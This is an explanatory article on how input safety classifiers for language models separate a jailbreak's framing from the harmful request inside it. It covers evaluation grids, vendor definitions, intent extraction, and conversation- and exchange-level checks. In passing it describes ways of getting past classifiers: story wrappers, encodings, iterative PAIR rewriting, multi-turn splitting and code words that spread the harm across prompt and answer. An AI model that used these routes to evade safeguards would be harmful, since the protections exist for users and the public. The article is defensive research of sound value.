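# How Input Safety Classifiers Weigh Framing Against Harmful Content in Jailbreak Defence

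## Input classifiers, jailbreak wrappers and the requests inside them

An input safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a large language model should answer a user's prompt. Companies that offer language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round those refusals. Most jailbreaks combine a request that the model ought to refuse with a good deal of other text, such as a story or a set of rules for a character, that makes the model more likely to comply. A classifier that blocks a jailbreak may have reacted to the request, to the text around it, or to both, and one blocked prompt is not enough to tell which. The difference matters because a classifier that reacts to the surrounding text could also block harmless prompts, such as a novelist's long story with an innocent question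 in it.

### Where the classifier sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts them by when they act. Some inspect the prompt before the language model receives it, some inspect the model's internal state while it runs, and others inspect the finished answer. An input classifier usually acts before the model does. It gives the prompt a score, often between 0 and 1, and ordinary code flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. Any other prompt goes to the guarded model, which may answer it or may refuse because of its own training. An output filter may then check the answer before the user sees it.

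Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, placed Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies, in front of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 970 test prompts, 720 of them labelled harmful. On its own, the small model answered 527 of the harmful prompts. With Jev blocking every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, it answered 17. Among the 250 harmless prompts, the number left unanswered rose from 3 to 27. Jev blocked 24 of the 27, and the small model refused the other 3.

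In another setup, Jev blocked only prompts that scored 0.9 or more, and checked the model's answers to prompts that scored between 0.3 and 0.9. Of the 250 harmless prompts, Jev stopped 1 at the input, the model refused 3, Jev held back 6 answers at the output, and 240 answers reached the user. A single "refusal rate" of 4% would not show how many of these refusals came from each component.

Since the guarded model can refuse requests by itself, a separate classifier needs some justification. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on open input classifiers from Astroware AI, gives the practical reason that developers can update, calibrate and monitor a guard independently of the assistant model. There is also evidence that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate behaviours. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models from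 early 2025 to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the queries it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

According to Wang and colleagues, an attack on a model guarded by an input classifier succeeds only if the classifier allows the prompt and the model still produces harmful content. Attack results against an unguarded model are therefore a poor predictor of results against a guarded one. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that a content filter catches many jailbreaks that had succeeded against a model alone.

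A flagged prompt is not always refused. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, which makes the final judgment. Other systems refer doubtful prompts to a person, so a published flag rate means little unless readers know whether it includes referrals. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, which looks for malicious instructions in the text that reaches a tool-using model. One version of it wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless inputs if referrals counted and 1.51% if only outright denials did.

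### Wrapper and payload

Someone who wants a recipe for onion soup can ask for it in one line. They could also write four paragraphs about a ship's cook, describe how he talks, and have an apprentice ask him how he makes his onion soup. The request for the recipe is the payload, and everything around it is the wrapper. Other wrappers give the model a persona, state a profession for the user, or put the request into a code.

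Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a large jailbreak dataset on the principle that a wrapper doesn't change how harmful a request is. They therefore kept each request's original label, harmful or harmless, when they wrapped it.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, make much the same distinction between what they call a prompt's goal and its framing. They borrow from framing theory, which studies how presentation alters choice. For example, people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality" although the facts are identical. In their formalism, a task has a set of rewards *r* and a set of penalties *q*, the framing *F* determines their weights ω(*F*), and the model complies when the weighted sum ω(*F*)·(*r* − *q*) exceeds a learned threshold. The formula is an idealisation, but it shows how a wrapper could push the sum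 over the threshold, and so make the guarded model comply, without changing the task or its harm.

Whether a request is harmful therefore doesn't depend on whether a model complies with it. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separately records whether each prompt's base request has harmful intent, whether the prompt has a wrapper, and whether a particular model produces harmful text. A harmful request is still harmful when its wrapper fails to persuade the model, so a classifier is correct to flag it.

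Wrapper and payload are harder to separate than they are in the soup example. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary and change only the user's intent or the framing, for instance to a journalistic, clinical or defensive one. Framing can therefore determine the label in this data, whereas it never does in Wu and Wei's. The two policies are compatible because they mostly apply to different kinds of text. Stage directions for a ship's cook reveal nothing about why the user wants an answer. A sentence that places a question about poisons in a hospital ward is relevant to the user's purpose if it is true, but an input classifier usually cannot check.

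Of the 261 wrappers in Wu and Wei's set, 257 are templates that surround the request with text. The other four encode the request itself, for example by replacing letters with digits. If a classifier cannot decode the result, it has no readable request to classify.

### The two-by-two grid

Prompts fall into four cells, depending on whether the payload is harmful and whether a wrapper surrounds it. Each letter stands for the share of prompts in its cell that a classifier flags.

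| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless payload** | *a*: the soup recipe, asked in one line | *b*: the soup recipe, asked inside the story |
| **Harmful payload** | *c*: a request that the policy forbids, asked in one line | *d*: the same forbidden request, inside the same story |

The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts the classifier flags, *c* for plain prompts and *d* for wrapped ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, *a* for plain prompts and *b* for wrapped ones. Each of these four rates describes one cell, so a tester has to subtract one cell from another to learn what affects the classifier's decisions.

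The content effect is *d* − *b*, the rise in the flag rate when a harmful payload replaces a harmless one in the same wrapper. Its counterpart for plain prompts is *c* − *a*. The wrapper effect is the change in the flag rate when the same payload is put into a wrapper, which is *b* − *a* for harmless payloads and *d* − *c* for harmful ones. These two values can differ in sign. For example, a story might make a soup recipe look more suspicious and a dangerous request less so.

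Luo and colleagues define the same comparisons using average scores instead of flag rates. Their harmfulness effect is the mean of *c* − *a* and *d* − *b*, and their wrapper effect is the mean of *b* − *a* and *d* − *c*. They add an interaction term, *d* − *c* − *b* + *a*, which is negative when wrapping shrinks the gap between harmful and harmless requests. Two opposite wrapper effects can cancel when averaged, so the separate differences are worth keeping.

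Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained *WildGuard*, an early open moderation tool, on both harmful and harmless prompts, each in direct and adversarial form. Its synthetic prompt-only items include 11,289 harmful and 11,411 harmless adversarial prompts, so treating adversarial style as a sign of harm would do little to help a classifier label them correctly. The direct prompts are less balanced, with 10,451 harmful and 3,086 harmless.

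Testers disagree about what a flag in cell *b* means. Mariaccia and colleagues exclude these flags from both their false-positive rate and their overall score, and report them separately as "adversarial sensitivity", because, they argue, a wrapper makes even a harmless query ambiguous. This argument has some merit, since hardly anyone puts a harmless request inside a known jailbreak template by accident. But under this scoring rule, a classifier can flag every wrapped prompt without losing points.

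### Two classifiers with the same detection rate

Invented numbers make the consequence easier to see. Suppose a tester takes 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, puts each to two classifiers, P and Q, first plainly and then inside the same story, and gets these flag rates:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless (*a*) | 2% | 2% |
| Wrapped, harmless (*b*) | 88% | 6% |
| Plain, harmful (*c*) | 35% | 92% |
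| Wrapped, harmful (*d*) | 90% | 90% |
| Content effect (*d* − *b*) | 2 points | 84 points |
| Wrapper effect, harmless payload (*b* − *a*) | +86 points | +4 points |
| Wrapper effect, harmful payload (*d* − *c*) | +55 points | −2 points |

A test set made only of jailbreaks and everyday questions covers cells *d* and *a*. P and Q perform identically on such a set, each detecting 90% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 2% of the everyday questions. They differ most on the soup recipe in the ship's-cook story, which P flags 88 times in 100. P's decision hardly depends on the payload when the wrapper is present, and it misses about two thirds of the harmful requests that come without one.

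Suppose 10,000 wrapped prompts arrive in a day. Most come from people writing fiction or playing games, and 100 are harmful. Each classifier flags 90 of the harmful prompts. P also flags 8,712 harmless prompts, and Q flags 594.

Flag rates can hide differences between scores that fall on the same side of the threshold. If P scored the wrapped soup recipes at 0.7 and the wrapped harmful requests at 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 would flag both groups, and the measured content effect would be near zero even though P scored the harmful requests higher. A threshold of 0.8 would flag only the harmful requests. Some researchers therefore compare scores directly or use a measure that does not depend on a threshold. Wu and Wei use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

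The tie between P and Q has a counterpart in real test data. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited a 5,000-item test set in which 65.6% of the items were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers. No wrapper held both harmless and malicious texts, so the label could be predicted from the wrapper alone, and *d* − *b* cannot be computed for any of the five. When they compared the same texts with and without wrappers, wrapping cut the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0%. This improvement could have come entirely from the wrappers rather than from better judgment of the texts. Wu and Wei avoid the problem by putting both requests of a pair into the same wrapper, character for character.

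### Kinds of classifier

Four kinds of classifier recur in this field. An attack detector, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, learns to recognise the form of a jailbreak, regardless of the request inside it. A content classifier learns to recognise harmful subject matter under a written policy, which in *HaloGuard 1.0* has 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. A generalist judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to classify prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues instruct theirs to output 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is benign, with no explanation. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers that the model already computes as it processes text. The simplest version described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) computes σ(*w*·*x* + *k*). It multiplies the activations *x* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant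 *k*, and applies the function σ to convert the result into a probability.

The kinds overlap because "probe" describes what a classifier takes as input and "attack detector" describes what it looks for. A probe can be trained on attack labels or harm labels, and could behave like P or Q.

The grid also has no place for requests that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. Mariaccia and colleagues put these in a separate "borderline" row and note that what counts as borderline varies with culture, jurisdiction and period. That leaves three questions about any input classifier. Does it respond to the wrapper, the payload, or both? How can a tester find out, when a common kind of test set would give P and Q the same score? And what should the system do when the prompt does not make clear whether answering the request would do harm?

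## What a classifier is asked to detect: an attack, harmful content or both

In the invented test above, classifier P flagged 88 of 100 harmless requests that sat inside a story. Those flags are errors if P's developer built it to recognise harmful requests, but correct if the developer built it to recognise jailbreak templates and the story is one. Much of the disagreement about how well input classifiers work comes from this choice of label, the answer a tester counts as correct for each prompt.

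### Three labels for the same four cells

Developers and testers use three main targets. The form target applies to attack detectors, and the content target applies to content classifiers. Under the whole-input target, a classifier should flag a prompt if answering it would do harm, given the request and everything around it.

| Target | Plain, harmless (*a*) | Wrapped, harmless (*b*) | Plain, harmful (*c*) | Wrapped, harmful (*d*) |
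|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of an attack | pass | flag | pass | flag |
| Harmful content | pass | pass | flag | flag |
| Harm of the whole input | pass | pass, unless the wrapper reveals a harmful purpose | flag | flag, unless the wrapper makes the request legitimate |

A perfect classifier for the form target would have a wrapper effect of 100 points and a content effect of zero, and one for the content target would have the reverse. The whole-input target has no fixed figures, because the correct answer in cells *b* and *d* depends on what the particular wrapper does.

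P and Q change places when the label changes. Their tester had 400 prompts, 100 in each cell, and the same flags give these results:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Form label: attacks flagged | 89% | 48% |
| Form label: other prompts flagged | 18.5% | 47% |
| Content label: harmful prompts flagged | 62.5% | 91% |
| Content label: harmless prompts flagged | 45% | 4% |

Q flags wrapped and plain prompts at almost the same rate, so it is useless as an attack detector but good as a content classifier. P is a passable attack detector, but it flags about a third of the plain harmful requests, and those flags count as mistakes under the form label. A leaderboard that ranks both by a single label would underrate one of them.

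### What developers say their classifiers detect

According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, this attack detector should label a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions to a language model, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". An order to drop all previous instructions and give a soup recipe is therefore malicious, while a polite request for help with a serious crime is benign. This definition is much narrower than "any prompt with a wrapper". It excludes the ship's-cook story, for example, because nothing in the story tells the model to disregard anything.

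Microsoft defines attacks more broadly for its own detector, Prompt Shields. Its list includes replacing the system's persona and asking for encoded output, and one example is a user who wants to talk only in URL encoding. The role-play category also covers prompts that give the system human qualities such as emotions or opinions, so a request to play a cook with strong feelings about onions might fall under it.

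Check Point sells an attack detector, formerly Lakera Guard, as part of a product called AI Guardrails. According to the detector's documentation, *Prompt Defense*, it is meant to flag prompts that manipulate, override or trick a model into disregarding its instructions or safety training, and to leave other text alone. Asking for a joke is out of scope, even if the developer doesn't want jokes. But one of the documentation's examples of an attack is a harmless request to summarise a text about a red dog that eats blue cheese, except for the part in brackets. It counts as an attack because it partly overrides the developer's instruction to summarise.

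A high score from such a detector doesn't mean that the request is dangerous. In its product overview, *AI Guardrails*, Check Point says that its threshold levels concern the detector's confidence, not the severity of the threat. The request about the dog could score higher than a plain question about how to commit a serious crime, which Check Point leaves to a separate content moderation filter.

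Even one vendor's labels can be hard to interpret. The model card for Meta's first Prompt Guard, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), lists separate labels for jailbreaks and "injections". The injection label covered any out-of-place command to a language model, and Meta intended it for third-party text, such as web pages, where no one expects instructions. *PromptShield* (2025), a study of injection detectors, reports that the classifier labelled the word "hello!" as an injection. The study used the jailbreak label instead, because Meta's developers indicated that it was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection. In the second version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta dropped the injection label, which it considered too broad to be useful.

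The model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's content classifier, lists 14 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and elections. Each category describes a kind of response, such as one that enables or encourages violent crime, but the classifier also judges prompts. Presumably a prompt is unsafe when it asks for such a response. The policy is broad in places. One category covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so an innocent question about a tenancy agreement could count as unsafe. Meta does not compare the classifier with competitors' models because, it says, they follow different policies and a direct comparison is impossible.

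The card also warns that a prompt attack could alter Llama Guard 4's verdict, because the classifier is itself a language model. Meta refers developers to Prompt Guard 2 for detecting such attacks. An attack's wrapper may therefore cause a content classifier to err even when the wrapper has no bearing on the correct label.

Developers choose what gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, detects. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells them to supply a written policy with definitions, criteria and examples, and contrasts this with "prebaked" models such as Llama Guard. The difference is one of degree, since the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also lets developers rewrite Llama Guard's categories. A developer could in principle write a gpt-oss-safeguard policy to detect attacks, harmful content or both.

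OpenAI's sample spam policy labels each text separately for whether it contains spam and whether it asks for spam. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" only asks for spam, while an advertisement pasted into the prompt only contains it. A content policy that doesn't separate the two gives the classifier no rule for whether a prompt that quotes something objectionable is a violation.

A written policy determines the correct label, but the classifier may still get it wrong. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model applied several policies to each text at once. It got every label right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI had trained it. The scoring was strict because a single wrong label made the whole answer wrong.

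AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines a jailbreak as a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety features in order to generate harmful content. This definition combines form and content. Read literally, it covers only cell *d* and excludes a request for a soup recipe inside a jailbreak template. A developer can also detect "both" by running an attack detector beside a content classifier and blocking a prompt if either one flags it. That approach targets cells *b*, *c* and *d*, so it is meant to block the soup request too.

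### Harmful intent and jailbreak success

Some evaluations of language models use a different label, which is whether a jailbreak worked. Wang and colleagues formalise this with a prompt *P*, a response *R* that the target model generates from it, and a harmful objective *G*. A judge, usually another classifier, decides whether *R* meets *G*. The attacker looks for the prompt with the highest value of

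Pr[JUDGE(*R*, *G*) = True], where *R* ~ LLM(*P*).

The probability is needed because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. It also depends on the model and the judge, neither of which is part of the prompt. Suppose an old model gives a harmful answer to a wrapped harmful request in six attempts out of ten, and its successor does so in none. If testers labelled prompts by success, they would label the same text harmful for the old model and harmless for the new one. A classifier that flagged it for both models would be counted as producing a false positive on the new one.

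Intent here means what the text asks for, not the sender's purpose, since a safety tester and a criminal can send identical prompts.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) argue in *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of input and output classifiers, that a classifier should block anything that could be dangerous and need not tell working jailbreaks from failed ones. They therefore exclude prompts optimised against one particular model. Meta likewise defines the scope of Prompt Guard 2 without regard to whether an attack is likely to succeed. Success still matters to operators of the whole system, because a missed prompt does no harm if the model refuses it. They can use success to decide which misses to fix first, but it is a poor basis for labelling prompts.

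### What a wrapper can do to the right label

The whole-input target requires a judgment about each wrapper, and wrappers differ in what they contribute.

Many wrappers add nothing to the request, like the one about the ship's cook and his apprentice. Farzam and colleagues give a more realistic example, a request for advice on protecting one's own work from piracy. They frame it first as a job for a film-script consultant and then as a part in a documentary drama, and keep the benign label for both. But the film-script version adds a request for legally sound user agreements, which might be enough to change the verdict under Llama Guard 4's category for legal advice. It's therefore worth checking whether a wrapper that seems to change only the framing has also changed the request.

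A wrapper can reveal a harmful purpose. One example in OpenAI's spam policy starts with a question about making a link look legitimate, which many web designers have an honest reason to ask. The rest of the sentence adds that visitors should then enter their private credentials, and OpenAI gives the whole prompt the policy's most severe label. A classifier that scored only the first half would have no reason to flag it.

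A wrapper can also supply context that makes a request legitimate, but it matters who supplies that context. Check Point's documentation gives the example of jokes about clowns, which are unwelcome from a funeral home's chatbot but may be just what a children's party organiser wants from one. The context there comes from the developer, who knows what the product is for, whereas the classifier has only the user's word when a user claims to be a nurse.

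Some context matters even if the user's claims are false, because it changes what the answer would contain. For example, a user who claims to be a forum moderator might paste in an insulting message and ask whether it breaks the forum's rules. The prompt contains an insult, but a good answer would be a judgment about the rules, even if the user is lying about being a moderator. A stated profession deserves less weight because it usually changes only how the answer is likely to be used.

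Finally, a wrapper can hide the payload. If someone writes the soup request in a cipher, its correct content label is still "harmless", even if the classifier cannot read it. Under Microsoft's definition, an encoding meant to get round the system's rules is itself an attack, so a classifier built to detect attacks can flag the prompt without decoding it. A classifier built to detect harmful content must either decode the text, pass it unread or treat it as suspicious. Treating unreadable text as suspicious is a decision about risk, and some harmless requests will be flagged as a result.

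### Whether to flag harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

The sharpest disagreement is about cell *b*. One side sees little wrong with a classifier that flags prompts in this cell, because ordinary users do not write jailbreaks. They would judge a classifier by its detection rate on very harmful requests that the guarded model would answer, and by its false-positive rate on real traffic. They consider artificial prompts that put recipes into jailbreak templates a distraction. If the model already refuses plainly worded harmful requests, they argue, an attack detector can catch the rest, at least when people copy known jailbreaks.

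The other side replies that novelists and players of role-playing games write long, convoluted prompts for innocent reasons, and that some jailbreak templates are nested stories that would suit many harmless requests. On this view, a proper classifier should distinguish a request for a pancake recipe from a request for bomb-making instructions, even when both appear inside the same story. Another objection is that a detector of known forms fails when somebody invents a new one, which the first side largely concedes in the case of skilled attackers.

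Each argument depends on facts about traffic. In the earlier example of a day's traffic, P flagged 8,712 harmless wrapped prompts and 90 harmful ones, so only about 1 flag in 100 was right by the content label. Suppose instead that ordinary users almost never write wrapped prompts, and that only 10 harmless ones arrive rather than 9,900. P, unchanged, flags about 9 of them and the same 90 harmful ones, so 10 flags in 11 are right.

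Which case is closer to reality depends largely on how broad the detector's definition of an attack is. A detector limited to explicit, known patterns, as Meta describes Prompt Guard 2, should flag few ordinary users. Ordinary users are much more likely to ask a model to adopt a persona, write in an odd format or skip part of a text, and Microsoft's and Check Point's definitions cover some of these requests. The claim that users do not write jailbreaks is plausible under the narrow definition but doubtful under the broad one.

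Benchmarks cannot settle this point. Waibl and colleagues labelled harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers as benign and found that dedicated jailbreak detectors flag many of them, so the mistake, if it is one, is common in cell *b*. But they did not test real deployment traffic, so we can't tell from their rates how often a real user would encounter it.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier that makes several judgments about a prompt at once, including whether it is safe and which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses, if any. They tried labelling a prompt "unsafe" whenever the classifier predicted a strategy, whatever its safety judgment, so that form alone could decide the verdict. F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, rose from 95.8 to 98.5 on HarmBench, a set built to test resistance to attacks,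 but fell from 73.0 to 70.3 on a moderation set from OpenAI. The average gain over five test sets was 0.2 points.

A rule based on predicted harm categories gained 0.7 points, and adding the jailbreak rule to it lowered the average again, from 87.7 to 87.3. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute the loss to false positives, particularly on ambiguous prompts, and left the jailbreak rule out of their default. The experiment may understate how much flagging prompts for their form lowers the score. GPT-4.1 generated strategy labels only for the unsafe prompts in the training data, so the classifier could have learned to detect a strategy mainly where there was also harm.

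The case for flagging form also depends on the guarded model refusing plain harmful requests. P misses 65% of those. If the model refuses 99% of the requests P misses, 0.65% of all plain harmful requests get an answer, compared with 32.5% if it refuses only half. Mariaccia and colleagues found that some models answered many queries that the same models had classified as harmful, so a developer who relies on refusals should first measure how often the model refuses harmful requests.

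Meta argued in the first Prompt Guard model card that less motivated attackers fall back on common techniques, which are easy to detect, and that elaborate prompts capable of defeating a model's safety training tend to be easier for a small classifier to spot. Both claims are reasonable for jailbreaks that circulate publicly, but they don't help with the first use of a new wrapper, when protection depends on how fast the developer notices it and updates the detector. Check Point says that it updates its guardrails daily. A day's delay may be tolerable for spam, where each message does a little damage, but it is much less tolerable if one answer could help somebody build a weapon.

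How much a flag in cell *b* harms the user also depends on what the developer does with it. Microsoft lets developers set Prompt Shields to annotate a prompt instead of blocking it, and suggests doing so when false positives are a problem. A developer could then send annotated prompts to a content classifier for the decision, and the person who asked for an onion soup recipe would still get it, perhaps after a short delay.

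## What text is judged: the prompt, the extracted request, the conversation or the answer

The message "How much of it would I need?" is harmless if the user has just asked about onions and alarming if they have just asked about a poison. Even a classifier with a perfect written policy can't tell the two cases apart without the earlier messages, so developers have to choose how much text a classifier reads. More text resolves more cases, but it usually takes more compute to process, and the classifier can't read the answer until the guarded model starts to write it.

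### The prompt alone

Judging one message at a time takes little compute because the classifier reads each message only once. Wang and colleagues note that a blocked prompt also uses none of the guarded model's computing time.

Some early checks ignored meaning. They computed a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, and flagged prompts with unusually high values. According to Wang and colleagues, this works only against attacks that contain unreadable strings of characters. The ship's-cook story is ordinary prose, so it would pass no matter what the apprentice asked for.

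Classifiers that respond to meaning do better with stories, but they still have to decode the text. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on jailbreaks written in a common encoding. One existing classifier caught all of them and two others caught none. Better training could presumably fix those failures. But it could not help a classifier judge "How much of it would I need?" from that message alone, because the information that decides the label is in another message.

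### A request extracted from the prompt

A developer can also have a language model restate what the prompt asks for, and then judge the restatement. The ship's-cook story would become "a recipe for onion soup".

In the two-by-two grid, a perfect restatement turns every wrapped prompt into a plain one. Classifier P from the invented example would then flag 2% of the harmless requests in stories instead of 88%. But it would detect only 35% of the harmful requests in stories, the same as its rate for plain harmful requests, instead of 90%. Classifier Q's detection rate would rise from 90% to 92%. Extraction therefore suits a classifier that recognises harmful content, like Q, but removes most of what an attack detector like P relies on.

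Two methods from 2024 are early versions of this idea. Intention Analysis needs no training and prompts the answering model to identify the essential intention of a prompt, with attention to safety and legality, and then to answer within its usual restrictions. Back-translation defences start from a draft answer by the answering model. A model infers the request likely to have produced that draft, and the system refuses the original prompt if the answering model refuses the inferred request.

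Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to restate requests themselves. Their method, Intent-FT, used 100 harmful requests, each written in a plain version and a jailbreak version. A teacher model received both versions, explained how the jailbreak version leads back to the plain request, and wrote a safe reply. The researchers then trained the answering model to produce this explanation and reply from the jailbreak version alone. They added about five harmless instructions for every harmful one, also with a statement of intent, so that the model wouldn't learn to state intent only for harmful requests. After training, a marker at the end of every prompt makes the model state the intent before it answers.

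The main test used 100 harmful requests and several attacks. In one attack, PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works or the attempts run out. Yeo and colleagues counted a request as a successful attack if any version got an answer that a judge model rated 10 out of 10 for harm.

| Requests for which PAIR succeeded | No added defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
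| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

Asking the model to identify the intention behind a prompt, without extra training, was enough to stop an attack that used a fixed story template. The attack succeeded for 49% to 86% of requests on the undefended models and for none under Intention Analysis. The extra training helped most against wrappers that an attacker could keep adjusting.

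Yeo and colleagues also compared Intent-FT with separate classifiers on the Llama model. One run used OpenAI's moderation service to check both prompts and answers, and another used Llama Guard 3, which took the prompt and answer together as input. With either classifier, the PAIR attack still succeeded for more than half of the requests. The OpenAI service also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam. Intent-FT lowered refusals on that set below those of the undefended Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. This is fair evidence against those two classifiers, but Llama Guard 3 is old, and Intent-FT changes the guarded model itself, so a developer cannot swap or update the defence separately.

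A more serious gap in the evidence is that these tests can't show whether Intent-FT taught the models to report a harmful intention whenever they see a jailbreak wrapper. The harmless training instructions had no jailbreak versions, so every wrapper in the training data held a harmful request, and the XSTest questions have no wrappers either. Testing the models on harmless requests in the same wrappers, such as requests for soup recipes, would reveal the problem if it exists.

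The framing can mislead the extraction step. In one of Yeo and colleagues' examples, a prompt presented a request for hacking instructions as research for a novel. Under Intention Analysis, Qwen restated the intention as storytelling, added that the user wanted to respect legal and ethical limits, and then gave the instructions. Qwen had repeated the prompt's framing as fact. A classifier given only this restatement would have had less reason to flag the request than one given the original prompt.

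The Intent-FT version of Qwen described the novel as a disguise, refused to give the instructions and offered more general help with the plot, which a real novelist would still have found useful. But treating context as a disguise can also remove what makes a request legitimate. For example, summarising the forum moderator's request as "the user supplies an insult" loses its purpose, which "the user wants a judgment on a message" would preserve. A sensible extraction step would keep details that change what the answer should contain, and would record claims about the user as claims, such as "the user says she is a nurse".

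Restating the request also takes time. Intention Analysis in its two-step form calls the model twice, and Intent-FT adds a passage of reasoning before every answer, even when the request is harmless. Yeo and colleagues suggest using a classifier to trigger the intention step only for suspicious prompts. The restatements could also help a separate judge. When the researchers gave Intent-FT's restatements to undefended models along with jailbreaks that had previously worked, GPT-4.1 mini resisted almost all of them and Llama resisted many more than before, but Qwen improved only a little.

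### The whole conversation

A session-level classifier reads the earlier messages along with the latest one, so it can work out what "it" refers to in a question like "How much of it would I need?" It also helps against attacks that divide a harmful request into less harmful questions or move towards it gradually over several messages.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could counter attacks split into smaller questions by including those questions in safety training. That might work, but honest users ask many of the same questions. A classifier that reads one message at a time has to flag a given question for everybody or nobody. A session-level classifier can pass it in most conversations and flag it when the other parts of the attack appear in the same conversation, which should reduce both missed attacks and false positives.

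Earlier messages can mislead a classifier as well as inform it. Twenty messages about a toxicology course make a question about a lethal dose look more innocent, but someone with bad intentions could write those messages too, spreading the deceptive framing over the whole conversation.

If a classifier rereads the whole conversation after each exchange, the amount of text it processes grows faster than the conversation. Suppose each exchange has 500 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Over 20 exchanges, a classifier that reads each exchange once reads 10,000 tokens. One that starts from the beginning each time reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 105,000 tokens. Developers can avoid much of this repeated processing by storing earlier results, but that uses more memory.

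Some misuse extends beyond one conversation. A model that operates a computer may also carry out a long series of actions that are each unremarkable. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe Anthropic's approach, in which a model summarises activity and then summarises the summaries. The text being judged is therefore a summary. This makes large volumes of activity manageable, but like any restatement, a summary could omit a crucial detail or repeat a cover story as fact.

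Looking across conversations also requires storing them, and some companies use Claude on the condition that Anthropic does not store theirs. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November Anthropic opened a public beta for these customers to look for misuse spread over many requests while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud.

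### The prompt and the answer together

The answer can settle doubts that the prompt leaves open. If the ship's cook replies with a recipe for onion soup, the story around the question no longer matters much.

A defence can check the answer as well as the prompt. Chang and colleagues counted a jailbreak as detected if a defence flagged either one. On ChatGLM3-6B, an old open model with weak safety training, adding the answer check raised Llama Guard 4's detection rate from 67.6% to 72.0%. The rate for OpenAI's moderation service rose only from 39.5% to 39.6%. These gains probably understate the value of checking answers, because when a jailbreak fails to get a harmful answer, the answer check has nothing to detect.

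Checking answers can also improve the check on prompts. Chang and colleagues' system, GuardrailAgent, compares prompts with a store of known jailbreaks. When it misses a jailbreak prompt but flags the answer, it adds the prompt to the store. When the store started empty, the detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after an average of 90 attacks. Since the system matches prompts by similarity, it might also start flagging harmless requests that use the same framing as stored jailbreaks. Only 100 of the 1,000 prompts in the researchers' harmless test set were role-play.

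Cunningham and colleagues started from Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, which checked prompts and answers separately. Testers had found jailbreaks that split the evidence between the two, so that neither looked harmful by itself. For example, if a user and a model agree to call onions "moonstones", the answer "Slice six moonstones and fry them gently" is puzzling on its own but clear next to the message that set up the code. Anthropic gives these jailbreaks as its reason for judging the answer together with the question.

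The replacement is an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then repeatedly rescores the prompt together with the answer so far as the guarded model writes. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. A classifier like P could still block the soup recipe at the first step, before there is an answer to show that the request is harmless. If users see the answer as it is written, they may also read some of it before the system stops it.

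Cunningham and colleagues took their existing type of input classifier, trained to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave it the answers too, which required no new training. It was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system used about 50% more compute than the old pair of input and output classifiers.

The developers reduced the computation needed with Anthropic's two-stage design, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a larger one. Since the small classifier cannot refuse anything, its false positives use some computing time but don't annoy users, so the developers can set its threshold low. In the first version, the small classifier used about a third as much computation per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit per exchange,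 the two stages together use roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average, less than half as much as running the large classifier on everything.

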